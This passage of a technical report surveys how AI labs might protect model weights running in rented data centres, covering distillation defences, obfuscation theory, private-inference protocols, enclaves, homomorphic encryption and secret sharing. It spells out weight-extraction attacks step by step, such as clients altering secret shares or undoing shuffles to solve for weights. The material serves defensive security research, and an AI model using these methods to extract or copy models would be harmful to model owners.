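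A student trained on marked text is supposed to inherit the mark, but in Liu and colleagues' benchmark this was unreliable. One of three methods often left no trace in the student, and another sometimes moved the detector's score in the wrong direction. Removing a mark can make the student less accurate. For one method, translating the marked answers into French and back before training lowered the student's accuracy from 58% to 49%. Liu and colleagues also tested a fingerprint, a set of questions meant to reveal whether one model descends from another, but it did not consistently rank distilled copies above unrelated models. Even a perfect watermark or fingerprint would only help the owner prove a theft after it had happened.

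### Why the server is unaffected

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another. All the defences above assume that the attacker has to send questions and wait for answers. A data centre that runs the lab's model in the ordinary way has the weights in memory before the first question arrives, and it usually also runs the software that does the rounding, counting or marking.

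| Defence | What it acts on | What the data centre can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, rounded or noisy scores | Scores after the last layer | Read the exact scores, or copy the weights that produce them |
| Hidden reasoning | Text on its way to the client | Read the reasoning in full |
| Rate limits and account bans | Incoming requests | Run its own copy without an account |
| Monitoring | Records of requests | Copy the weights without making a request |
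| Altered or watermarked text | The choice of each token | Run the copied weights without the code that alters the text |

A lab could train a mark or a distortion into the weights, so that any copy would include it. Allouah and colleagues discuss one such defence, DOGe, which retrains the model's last layer to make its answers less useful for training a student model. But a thief with the weights could retrain that layer. A fingerprint should also match an exact copy much better than a distilled one, because an exact copy gives the same answers as the original. But the lab can check for a match only if it can query the suspect model, and a government that uses a stolen model only for its own research has no reason to allow that.

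The data centre is also well placed to distil the model, because it sees every hospital's scan and every diagnosis without needing fake accounts. Anthropic says that resellers between the client and the model already do this. It says MiniMax set up a shell company to resell American models and probably used it to collect the conversations.

### Encrypting the answer

Themis and Cerium encrypt the answer so that only the client can read it. This stops the data centre from collecting diagnoses or training on them, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to read.

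Private inference may even make it easier for the client to extract the model. The lab can no longer read the questions, so it cannot look for suspicious ones and can do little more than count requests. If the client decrypts the full list of scores to choose the next token, it also receives exactly what the last-layer attack needs, which is more than any commercial service offered when Carlini and colleagues carried out that attack.

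### The limit set by the answers

Even if the server learned nothing about the weights, anyone who obtained answers could still solve for some of the weights or train a copy. Hiding the weights cannot prevent this, because useful answers carry information about the model. A protocol that also shows the client values from inside the network reveals more.

Hiding the weights is still well worth doing. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker's copy of a network was 4.24 times as accurate when the attacker could read the whole network as when the network sat entirely inside an enclave and returned only labels. The attacker's queries were limited to fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, so the gap would probably shrink for an attacker who could make millions of queries.

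Distillation mostly copies what the thief asks about, while stolen weights include everything the model can do. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because in Anthropic's research, distillation could help a model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects.

### Could the lab scramble the program itself?

The lab might try to give the data centre an obfuscated version of the model, scrambled so that it runs normally but is impossible to understand. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) showed that no method can obfuscate every program in this way.

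Their definition is strict. An obfuscator *O* turns a program *P* into a program *O*(*P*) that computes the same function and is not too much larger or slower. It must also act as a "virtual black box". For every efficient attacker *A* who studies the scrambled code, there must be an efficient simulator *S* who can only send inputs to *P* and see the outputs, such that

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*<sup>*P*</sup> = 1]| ≤ ε

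where ε becomes negligible as the program grows. In other words, if reading the scrambled code lets someone answer a yes-or-no question about the program, they could have answered it almost as well by just using the program.

The proof builds programs for which this fails. Program *C* contains two long random passwords. It returns the second if someone enters the first, and 0 for anything else. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on the first password, and returns 1 if the result is the second. Anyone who holds *C*'s code, however scrambled, can feed it to *D* and get 1. If *C* is a dummy that always returns 0, *D* returns 0. Someone who can only query the two programs has no code for *C* to give to *D*, so they cannot tell the real *C* from the dummy without guessing a password. Barak and his co-authors then combined the two into a single program and extended the result to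 logic circuits.

Neural networks can imitate logic circuits. For example, if *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, *f*(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. Some networks therefore compute these awkward functions, so no method can turn every possible network into a virtual black box. But these networks are contrived, and there is no reason to expect a radiology model to resemble them. The theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating the radiology model, though it doesn't provide a way to do it.

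The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that the scrambled versions of two programs look alike if the programs have the same size and behaviour. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve it from well-studied assumptions. Indistinguishability obfuscation does not guarantee that the weights stay hidden, and the known constructions are far too slow for a large network.

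The theorem applies to a program that the attacker has in full and can run alone. It does not rule out a server that computes on encrypted weights and needs someone else's key to read the result, or two servers that each hold half of every weight.

Even with a perfect obfuscator, the data centre could copy the scrambled program and run it for its own purposes as often as it liked, without learning the weights. It could also train an ordinary copy of the model by querying the program and training on its answers, and the lab would have no account to ban. The lab therefore has to control who can run the model as well as who can read its weights.

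## Does isolating the client help?

Cryptographers working on model theft have mostly tried to stop the client from stealing the weights. Some protocols keep a client, such as a hospital, from learning the lab's model even when the client cheats. Others give up part of that protection for speed, or put the model in a sealed part of the client's own processor. What such a scheme offers a lab that rents its data centre depends on who can still read the weights when the scheme works perfectly.

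### How a cheating client reads the weights

In the interactive method described earlier, the client ends each step with a secret share of the result, which it encrypts and sends to the server for the next layer. The server cannot tell whether the client sent the share it received. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a client can recover the whole model by sending altered shares.

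Suppose the small layer with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) is the last one in the network. In an honest run it receives (4, 5), and the client learns (13, 15). The client then repeats the query but adds 1 to its share of the first number. Because the shares add up to the layer's input, the layer now receives (5, 5), and the client learns (15, 15). The difference, (2, 0), is the first column of *W*, and the client can compute it without knowing that the layer received (4, 5).

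Further back in the network, *f* is an obstacle because it turns every negative number into zero, erasing information about the layer before it. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' slides explain how the client can cancel *f*. Suppose a layer's result is −4. With two-digit numbers as before, 96 represents −4, and 50 to 99 represent negative numbers.

| Step | Server's share | Client's share | Hidden number |
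|---|---|---|---|
| The layer produces its result | 40 | 56 | 96, meaning −4 |
| The client adds 30 to its share | 40 | 86 | 26 |
| The two compute *f* and get new shares | 81 | 45 | 26, since *f* leaves positive numbers alone |
| The client subtracts 30 from its share | 81 | 15 | 96, meaning −4 |

An honest run would have sent 0 to the next layer. If the client cheats this way throughout the network, it removes every *f*, leaving a chain of multiplications and additions that it can solve like ordinary equations.

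The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's answers. It recovered the weights exactly and worked on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier attack could handle. A lab that adopted a semi-honest protocol to protect its customers would therefore have made its model easier for those customers to steal.

A client can also cheat to change a model's outputs instead of copying the model. Xue (2026) did this in *RobPI* against several private inference protocols, using 3 to 8 times fewer queries than ordinary attacks need. Xue's defence, which adds noise to the scores and to values inside the network, cut the attack's success rate by about 92%.

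### Checking the client's shares

*Muse* and its successors stop the attack by attaching a tag to every number that the client could alter. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key that the server picks. With a key of 37, the tag of −4, which is stored as 96, is 37 × 96 = 3,552, or 52 after keeping only the last two digits. The client and server hold the tag in shares as well, so the client sees neither the whole tag nor the key.

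When the client adds 30 to its share, the hidden number becomes 26, whose tag should be 37 × 26 = 962, or 62 modulo 100. The tag shares still add up to 52. To avoid detection, the client would have to add 37 × 30 = 1,110, or 10 modulo 100, to its tag share, but it cannot calculate that amount without the key.

In the newest of these protocols, *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026), the server checks all the tags together at the end. It sends the client a list of random multipliers, which the client uses to combine its shares of all the possible mismatches into one number. The server adds its own total to that number, and the sum is zero if every tag fits. The server sends its share of the final answer only if the sum is zero, so a client that cheated gets no answer to its query.

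If the client in the example adds 50 instead of 30, the correct tag changes by 0 when the key is even and by 50 when it is odd, so the client can guess the new tag half the time. Real protocols that count in powers of two have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues fix this by calculating the tags with *s* extra binary digits, a method they take from Cramer and others. This reduces a cheating client's chance of guessing correctly to 2<sup>−*s*</sup>, which is about one in a trillion for 40 extra digits.

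The client can also cheat in the garbled circuit that computes *f*. It obtains the encrypted versions of its inputs through oblivious transfer, which cannot check that the inputs are the right ones. *Muse* replaces this step with one that gives the client the encrypted inputs only if its share matches its tag.

### What the checks cost

Once the client's input arrives, *Muse* takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead is in the preparation, which needs about 20 times the semi-honest protocol's communication but can be done beforehand. General-purpose protocols that tolerate cheating were 13 to 21 times slower than *Muse*.

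Protocols have quickly become more efficient since *Muse*. *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022), cuts communication by a factor of 23 to 29 and runs up to 11.4 times faster than *Muse*, mainly because it redesigns the step that computes *f*. They reported that it beat the best semi-honest system of the time. *SIMC 2.0*, by Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), is 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than *SIMC*. On a seven-layer network that classifies tiny images, *CRISP* reduces the traffic for one query from *SIMC*'s 2,244 megabytes to 136, and the time from 34.5 seconds to 22.4. However, *CRISP* needs matching random numbers that the client cannot tamper with, which Fang and colleagues suggest getting from a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a separate protocol.

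Fang and colleagues also found a possible leak in *SIMC*. If a developer speeds it up with reusable garbled circuits, the client may be able to link the encrypted values to the real ones. It would then see the inputs and outputs of each *f* and could find the weights by ordinary regression. In their test on one layer, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001. *SIMC*'s security proof covers only the basic version, without this optimisation.

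These systems handle image networks whose *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. *SecDTD* (2026), a protocol for the transformers used in language models, still assumes that both client and server are semi-honest, like the earlier systems it builds on, so its security guarantees don't cover a client that alters its shares.

### The server's copy

Lehmkuhl and colleagues had good reasons to suspect the client. A service has one server but many clients, who have varied motives and can easily stay anonymous. Xu and colleagues repeat the argument and add that a reputable organisation usually maintains the server. If the radiology lab runs its own machines, this reasoning is right. Any of its customers might be a competitor posing as a hospital, and a protocol like *CRISP* blocks an attack that would let that competitor steal the whole model.

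In all of these protocols, though, the server multiplies by a matrix *W* that it can read. Fang and colleagues call it the "plaintext weight matrix held by the server", and Chandran and colleagues write of "a model owner (or, the server)" as if the two were always the same. So if the model runs in a rented data centre, the operator has the entire model even when the protocol works perfectly.

The operator's reputation doesn't help much here. A reputable company may hesitate to depart from the protocol because a wrong answer or a failed check could expose it, but it can copy the weights while following the protocol.

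Security against a "malicious server" also doesn't necessarily mean security against theft. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, uses the phrase for a server that departs from the protocol or secretly runs a low-quality model. Its goal is to protect a client from paying for bad answers.

The client still matters to a lab that fears its data centre, because the two may collude. Even if the lab keeps the weights unreadable on the rented machines, the operator could open an account, or pay a hospital to share one, and use the client's side of the protocol to extract them. Hiding the weights from the server therefore achieves little if the protocol lets a client shift its secret shares.

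The tags would have to change too. In *Muse* and its successors, the server chooses the key, so a colluding server could give it to the client, and every altered share would pass. A lab that distrusts both the server and the client needs to keep the key itself or split it between parties that don't collude.

### Letting the client compute *f* alone

Computing *f* jointly is slow as well as risky. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, cite estimates that such steps take 75% to 90% of the total time. An alternative called linear-only encryption lets the client compute *f* alone. The server multiplies encrypted numbers by *W* and returns the result. The client decrypts it, computes *f* in ordinary arithmetic, then encrypts the output and sends it back for the next layer. Transformers run tens of times faster this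 way than when everything stays encrypted.

The speed-up is smaller for SAFHIRE, a system for image networks described in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025). SAFHIRE needs no polynomials, and it needs no bootstrapping because the client's fresh encryption does the same job. With a network of 21.8 million weights, it classified an image in 88 minutes, against three hours for Orion, a leading system that keeps the computation encrypted throughout. Using coarser numbers cut the time to 62 minutes but lowered accuracy from 70% to 49%.

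The client now sees the plain result of every layer, so it can recover *b* and *W* using the same test inputs as the malicious server described at the beginning.

Designers therefore shuffle the results. If a layer produces (13, 15, −4), the server might reorder them as (−4, 13, 15) and send them to the client in encrypted form. The client computes *f* on each and returns (0, 13, 15), and the server restores the original order to get (13, 15, 0). This works because *f* treats each number separately. The server picks a new order each time, and a list of 100 numbers has more than 10<sup>157</sup> possible orders.

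Biswas and colleagues concluded that a cheating client could learn a layer's weights only in an unknown order. For layers where the server also shuffles the inputs, they thought the client could learn only which weight values occur. They knew of no attack that could use weights in an unknown order. Their formal privacy guarantee holds only if the noise in the server's replies has a property that they observed in experiments but did not prove.

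### Undoing the shuffle

Li and colleagues showed that the number of possible orders gives little protection, because a client doesn't have to guess. Their attack on transformers has three steps:

1. The client sends the same prompt tens of thousands of times. The results differ very slightly from run to run, because the protocol rounds numbers after multiplying them and the rounding is randomly off by one unit. In SecretFlow-SPU, a widely used framework, the unit is about 0.000004.
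2. The client lines up the shuffled lists. If one run gives (0.31, −1.20, 0.74) and the next gives (−1.21, 0.75, 0.30), it is obvious which numbers belong together. For long lists, a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total difference.
3. The client now has thousands of inputs to each layer, all in one order, and the matching outputs, also in one order. The tiny differences between runs make them separate equations, and the client solves these for the weights.

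The recovered weights have their rows and columns in the wrong order, but the network still gives the same answers as the original because the client uses the same order for one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs. For example, if the client has the small layer with its columns swapped, so that its rows are (1, 2) and (3, 0), the swapped input (5, 4) still gives 13 and 15.

The client follows the protocol exactly and sends no false shares, so tags like those in *Muse* would not catch it.

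Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small open language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. At the framework's usual precision, it correctly paired at least 2,046 of the 2,048 numbers in Pythia's longest lists. The stolen weights mostly differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01 in L1 norm, a measure based on absolute differences. Together, these small errors raised perplexity from 31.8 to 44.5 for Pythia and from 21.1 to 47.9 for GPT-2. At most six minutes of further training lowered it to 32.4 and 21.2, nearly matching the originals.

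By one estimate, the queries would cost about one dollar per model at ordinary commercial prices, assuming one-word replies. Encrypted inference takes far more computing, so a real service would charge more, but the price would still be tiny for a model. GPT-2 also needed about 49,000 queries, which would take nearly 14 hours at one second each.

It is less clear how far the attack extends to large models. The runs are so alike that the equations barely differ, and small errors grow when the client solves them. Li and colleagues compensated with 16 times as many queries as the theory requires, and they acknowledge that accuracy falls as models get bigger. Some systems also encrypt part of the attention step, in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. On these systems, the attack recovered one combined group of attention weights less accurately and could not recover another. Li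 and colleagues also did not attack SAFHIRE, whose exact whole-number arithmetic lacks the random rounding they rely on. Still, their result contradicts the claim that shuffled weights are useless to a thief.

They suggest two repairs. The first is to add noise, which would make the lists harder to line up, but only a little can be added before the model's answers get worse. The second is to also compute layer normalisation jointly and in secret, so that the client would always lack either the inputs or the outputs of each multiplication. This would slightly increase the delay. They did not report testing either repair.

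Some designers no longer claim to protect the model. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ran a public model for DNA sequences with the same division of labour and no shuffling. One classification took 6,683 seconds on one accelerator. They write that "model confidentiality is not claimed", since a determined client could extract the weights from what it sees and the computing provider holds them in plaintext anyway.

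Even a perfect shuffle would not protect the model from the provider of the rented data centre, because in SAFHIRE the server stores the weights in plaintext and chooses the shuffle order itself. Linear-only encryption is faster, but it means the client could steal the lab's model as well as the provider.

### Sending the sealed model to the client

The lab can also do without a separate server. *MLCapsule* (2018) proposed guarded offline deployment, in which the model runs on the client's own machine. *eNNclave*, by Schlögl and Böhme, does this with an enclave on the client's processor, and its set-up goes like this:

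1. The processor's manufacturer builds a unique private key into each chip and publishes the matching public key.
2. The lab sends the hospital an enclave program that contains no secrets, and the hospital loads it.
3. The chip creates a new pair of keys for this program and signs a statement that identifies the program and gives its new public key.
4. The lab checks the signature and confirms that nobody has changed the program. It then encrypts the secret weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and sends them over.
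5. The hospital's computer feeds a scan through the public part of the network and passes the result into the enclave, which computes the remaining layers and returns a diagnosis.

After the fourth step the hospital needs no connection to the lab, so the scans never leave the building. (The prototype simplifies the set-up by encrypting the weights on the hospital's disk with a key tied to the chip and the program.)

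Part of the network is public because the enclave had little memory. Intel's processors reserved 128 megabytes for all enclaves together, which left room for about 31 million numbers. Schlögl and Böhme therefore took the early layers from a published image network, left them unchanged, and trained only the last few layers, which hold everything particular to the lab. The program saves more space by decrypting these last layers one at a time. This design suits a radiology model built on top of a public one, but not a trillion-weight model that a lab trained entirely itself, since every layer would be secret and the weights would take up about 16,000 times the reserved memory.

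If a sealed model works perfectly, only the lab has a readable copy of the secret weights, unlike in the tagged and shuffled protocols. Elsewhere, the weights appear in plaintext only inside the chip. But the chip belongs to the client, who now plays the server's role. Schlögl and Böhme describe their attacker as a malicious client who owns the system and controls everything outside the enclave, including the input data and the disk. A malicious data centre would have the same control.

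They assume that this attacker cannot exploit side channels, such as timing or memory use, that leak information about a computation. They acknowledge, though, that researchers had found such attacks on Intel's enclaves. *MLCapsule* already cited Foreshadow, an attack that extracted the keys that Intel's enclaves depend on. If the enclave fails, the hospital has the secret layers permanently.

The lab also can no longer see the queries, so it cannot watch for clients who are collecting answers to train a copy. Schlögl and Böhme point out that the enclave could count queries with a counter that can only go up, so the lab could still charge for use or set a limit, but they did not build this.

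The five steps don't require the hospital to own the machine. The lab could load the same program in the rented data centre, where the safety of the weights would depend on how well the chip resists its owners. The lab would also have fewer owners to guard against. A spam filter sold to a thousand companies sits on at least a thousand machines, and a single customer who breaks one enclave can copy the secret layers for everyone else.

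## Can servers run a model that none of them can read?

A data centre can run the lab's model without holding a readable weight. The lab can encrypt the weights before it delivers them, or it can split each weight between several data centres so each holds only random-looking numbers. Neither method needs a special chip. Encrypted weights make the computation very slow, and split weights are safe only if the data centres don't pool their numbers.

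### Two keys in one ciphertext

If the weights and the scan are both encrypted under one key, whoever holds that key can decrypt both. If the hospital held it, the data centre could send the encrypted weights to the hospital and get them back decrypted. If the lab held it, the lab could read the scans. E2DM, an earlier system, left the key with a third party that both sides had to trust.

Multi-key homomorphic encryption, which López-Alt and others proposed in 2012, lets each side keep its own key. In 2019, Chen, Dai and colleagues, in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, presented what they believe was the first practical implementation that packs many numbers into each ciphertext. With two parties, a ciphertext has three parts, (*c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>), and decrypts as

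*m* ≈ *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>

where *s*<sub>1</sub> is the lab's secret key and *s*<sub>2</sub> is the hospital's. Decryption multiplies the ciphertext by the list (1, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>), entry by entry, and adds up the results. The answer is approximate because real schemes add small random errors.

Suppose the lab's key is 3, the hospital's key is 7, and everyone keeps only the last two digits, as in the earlier toy scheme. The data centre has to multiply the weight 2 by the input 4.

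1. The lab encrypts 2 as (39, 21, 0), because 39 + 21 × 3 = 102. The hospital encrypts 4 as (27, 0, 11), because 27 + 11 × 7 = 104.
2. The data centre multiplies every entry of one ciphertext by every entry of the other. It gets 53, then 67 to go with the lab's key, 29 to go with the hospital's key, and 31 to go with the product of the two keys. This is a valid encryption of 8, because 53 + 67 × 3 + 29 × 7 + 31 × 21 = 1,108.
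3. The ciphertext now has a fourth entry, and each further multiplication would add more. To remove it, the data centre uses an encryption of the product of the keys, 21, in the usual three-part form: (22, 12, 9). It multiplies this by 31 and adds it to the other three entries, which gives (35, 39, 8). This step is called relinearization.
4. The data centre sends 39 to the lab and 8 to the hospital. The lab computes 39 × 3 and returns 17. The hospital computes 8 × 7 = 56. These are partial decryptions.
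5. Adding 35, 17 and 56 gives 108, which is 8.

Nobody knows both keys, so nobody can directly encrypt the product of the keys for the third step. Each party publishes a public key and an encryption of its own secret key, and the data centre combines the lab's published material with the hospital's. It can do this in advance for each pair of parties or repeat it at every multiplication. Repeating it takes about a third more time but saves storage and adds less error.

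Without added error, the lab's partial decryption would reveal its key, since 3 is the only key that turns 39 into 17. Each party therefore adds a random error to its partial decryption, large enough to hide its key but small enough to keep the answer correct.

*SONNI* (2025) explains that the pieces can be combined only if there is a partial decryption for every key. If the hospital keeps its 56 to itself, only the hospital learns the result. The data centre can run the encrypted model on its own inputs as often as it likes, but it cannot read any answer without the lab. The lab can therefore count queries and refuse them, which it could not do with a perfectly obfuscated program. But the lab has to stay online for every query and be careful about what it agrees to decrypt, because a data centre that breaks the protocol can abuse this step.

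### Recognising one handwritten digit

Chen and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their network has one convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights over the image, and two layers like those in the earlier examples. It squares its numbers instead of replacing negative ones with zero, because squaring takes only one multiplication. The network has about 55,000 weights and is shallow enough that the server never has to bootstrap.

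On one thread of a laptop, the server took 1.8 seconds to classify an image. The client took 0.03 seconds to encrypt the image, and the owner took 0.24 seconds to encrypt the model, which it has to do only once. The network recognised about 98.4% of the test digits, the same as without encryption. The server multiplies some results by a list of zeros and ones before passing them on, because leftover entries could reveal partial sums to the client.

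For comparison, Gazelle, an interactive protocol of the kind described earlier, took 0.03 seconds on MNIST, but its server normally reads the weights.

Chen and colleagues assume a semi-honest server but make no assumption about collusion. Even if the data centre and the hospital pool everything they have, they lack the lab's key, so they learn nothing from the encrypted weights. The hospital can still train a copy of the model on the answers it collects, as any client can.

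The encrypted model takes up 18.5 megabytes, or about 340 bytes per weight. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would take up about 340 terabytes instead of two.

### Why encrypted weights are slow

To multiply a ciphertext by a weight it can read, the server only has to multiply each entry by that weight, as in the earlier toy scheme. The ciphertext keeps its shape, and the server needs no keys.

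Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more products than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext, and it also requires a relinearization. The random errors grow faster too, as Yang, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, so the server must either bootstrap sooner or start with larger ciphertexts. On Chen and colleagues' laptop, one multiplication with relinearization took 59 milliseconds under one key, 165 milliseconds with two parties' keys and 1.8 seconds with eight.

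Even systems with readable weights need some multiplications between two encrypted values, which are slower than multiplications with only one. In a transformer's attention step, the server multiplies two matrices that both depend on the client's prompt, so both are encrypted. The weight matrices are normally unencrypted, according to *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025). Encrypting them makes every multiplication by a weight the slower kind.

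In small tests, the slowdown from encrypting the weights looks modest. *ArctyrEX* (2023) ran the same MNIST network with and without encrypted weights, and encryption roughly doubled the time. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) examines encrypting only some of the weights, but this saves less than one might expect because part of the work is the same whether or not the weights are encrypted. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats the choice of whether to encrypt the weights as a detail that "eventually only affects latency".

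For large models, latency is the main obstacle, and the gap is probably wider than a factor of two. Many of the tricks that made encrypted inference faster work only if the server can read the weights:

- You and colleagues' compiler stores the weights in a compact form and encodes them when the GPU needs them. Someone has to know the weights to do that.
- Cerium stores repeated values once. Encryption makes two equal weights look different, so nothing repeats.
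- *Fiona* (2026) uses weights that take only three values. A server that cannot tell which weights are zero cannot skip them.
- Yang and colleagues have the client encrypt a random mask in advance. When the real input arrives, the client sends it with the mask subtracted, and the server multiplies the difference by the weights in ordinary arithmetic. With encrypted weights, that last step would be encrypted arithmetic again.

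Memory would also be a problem. A ciphertext is about twice as large as an encoded plaintext, so the 112 terabytes of encoded weights that Cerium started from would become more than 200.

Based on Chen and colleagues' timings, multiplying by eight billion encrypted weights would take roughly 45 hours per token on their laptop. Their ciphertexts hold up to 8,192 numbers, so each token needs at least about a million ciphertext multiplications, at 165 milliseconds each. A GPU would be far faster, and the server could save time by adding up many products before relinearizing. But the estimate leaves out rotations, bootstrapping and everything between the matrix multiplications.

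### The largest encrypted models

The largest network run with encrypted weights appears to be AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, in *HeLayers* (2020). The original AlexNet has about 60 million weights. Themis, Cerium and the system by You and colleagues all run a language model with eight billion weights, more than a hundred times as many, but the server can read those weights.

*HeLayers* is software that searches for the most efficient way to arrange a network's numbers in ciphertexts. For AlexNet, it had 1,360 arrangements to choose from. Testing 40 of them on real encrypted data took almost ten hours. The software normally uses a simulator instead, which reached the same choice in 6.4 seconds.

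Another way to save time is to run only a small part of the network in the cloud. In *PRICE* (2026), Nguyen, Bui and colleagues use a trusted machine near the client, such as a hospital's own gateway, to run nearly the whole network without encryption. That machine then encrypts the result and sends it to the cloud, which computes only the last layer. Classifying an image took 57 to 185 milliseconds in total.

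*PRICE* gives the cloud the last layer's weights as plaintext diagonals and encrypts only the features from the image, although it says that the cloud stores an "encrypted final-layer classifier". For the largest task, the cloud can read 768,000 weights. It cannot copy the rest of the network, but the hospital's gateway can.

*Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) avoids the overhead of two keys by having an enclave in the data centre create a single key. After checking the enclave's attestation, the lab encrypts the weights and the hospital encrypts the scan, both with the enclave's public key. The ordinary part of the server does all the arithmetic on ciphertexts. The enclave decrypts only the final result, then encrypts it again for the hospital.

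This way, the lab doesn't have to decrypt every answer, and the enclave needs little memory because it never runs the network. But the key that unlocks the whole model is now inside a chip that the data centre owns. Liu and Zhang leave side-channel attacks on the enclave out of scope.

### Splitting every weight between two servers

Secret sharing uses no ciphertexts. Suppose the lab splits its weights between data centres A and B, and everyone counts modulo 16. The lab splits the weight 3 into 11 and 8, which add up to 19, or 3 modulo 16. The hospital splits its input, 5, into 7 and 14, which add up to 21, or 5 modulo 16. One share alone reveals nothing, however much computing power its holder has, as *SecureRouter* (2026) points out, whereas encryption is only as strong as the mathematical problem behind it.

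To multiply two shared numbers, the servers use a Beaver triple: two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. Someone prepares the triple in advance and gives each server a share of each number. Here *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *c* = 12.

| | A's share | B's share | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Input | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| *a* | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| *b* | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| *c* | 3 | 9 | 12 |
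| Weight − *a* | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Input − *b* | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Product | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The servers first subtract their shares of *a* and *b*, which gives the sixth and seventh rows. They send each other these results and add them up, so both servers now see 1 and 15. The weight is therefore *a* + 1 and the input is *b* + 15, and their product is

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 15) = *c* + *b* + 15*a* + 15.

Each server computes its share of the product from the shares it holds. A gets 3 + 10 + 75 + 15 = 103, which is 7 modulo 16. B gets 9 + 12 + 195 = 216, which is 8 modulo 16. Only A adds the final 15, because otherwise it would be counted twice. The two results add up to 15, which is 3 × 5.

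Neither server can work out the weight from the 1, because *a* is random and neither server knows it. But each triple is safe for only one multiplication. If the servers used the same *a* for another weight, 7, they would see 5 instead of 1, and subtracting would tell them that the two weights differ by 4.

The lab also has to decide who makes the triples. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, some systems use a trusted dealer, and at least one has the client do it. The client is a poor choice for a lab worried about theft. A hospital that made the triple knows that *a* is 2, so if either data centre tells it about the 1, it can work out that the weight is 3. The hospital could recover the whole model this way with the help of just one dishonest operator.

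### Adding a third server

With three servers, the triples are unnecessary. The lab splits the weight 3 into 6, 4 and 9, and the hospital splits the input 5 into 2, 8 and 11. Each server holds two of the three shares of each number: A has the first and second, B the second and third, and C the third and first.

The product of the two sums consists of nine smaller products, and for each of them some server holds both factors. A computes 6 × 2 + 6 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 68, which is 4 modulo 16. B computes 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 + 9 × 8 = 148, or 4. C computes 9 × 11 + 9 × 2 + 6 × 11 = 183, or 7. The three results add up to 15. The servers then exchange masked results so that each again holds two shares for the next multiplication.

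This is called replicated secret sharing. Li and colleagues find that neither it nor Beaver triples is clearly better. Beaver triples are faster once the input arrives, but replicated sharing does well when preparation is included.

The third server makes theft easier, though. Any two of the three hold all the shares, as *PraxiMLP* (2025) notes, so a thief still has to corrupt only two data centres and can now choose the weakest pair.

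Larger groups of servers can do better with Shamir's method, which hides a number in a polynomial and gives each server one point on it. Two points determine a line and three determine a parabola, so the lab can choose how many servers a thief must corrupt by choosing the polynomial's degree. In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues pack several numbers into each polynomial, which reduces communication but also weakens security. With seven servers and one number per polynomial, any three servers learn nothing. With two numbers, only groups of up to two are guaranteed to learn nothing. In both cases, any four servers can recover everything.

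### How fast it runs

Here too, the steps between the matrix multiplications take most of the running time, because the servers have to exchange many messages to compare hidden numbers with zero or compute their exponentials.

The 2023 paper on PUMA, "Secure inference of llama-7b in five minutes", is among the earlier work that *Comet* (2025) cites. PUMA took five minutes to generate a single token. That was slow, but the model had seven billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as AlexNet.

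Since then, the fastest systems have moved to GPUs and function secret sharing. In this technique, a dealer splits a function, such as "is this number below zero?", into two keys and gives one to each server. The servers reveal the hidden number with a random mask added, and each applies its key to the masked number to get a share of the answer. The servers do not need to exchange messages while applying the keys.

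One such system is Sigma, from 2024. *FuseFSS* (2026), by Ma, Li and Schmid, handles the steps between the multiplications with one general design instead of a separate protocol for each. It runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma on BERT and GPT-style language models, sends 9% to 16% less data while answering, and needs keys 20% to 24% smaller.

But this speed does not automatically come with hidden weights. Ma and colleagues treat the model as public unless they state otherwise, since they mainly want to protect the client's prompt. They say their method also works when the weights are secret-shared. A lab that wants to hide its weights would need that version, and the multiplications would then take more work, because a server can multiply its share of the input by a public weight without any messages or triples.

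Zhang and colleagues' protocol secret-shares the weights among the servers. On image networks, it was up to 1.8 times as fast as the earlier system for large groups of servers and sent up to 6.8 times less data. It could also run VGG16, a deeper image network on which the earlier system ran out of memory.

*SecureRouter* takes another approach to speed, keeping a pool of encrypted models and picking a suitable one for each query without revealing the choice. But its two computing parties are the user and the model provider, so it doesn't address the case of a lab that rents someone else's machines.

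### When one server cheats

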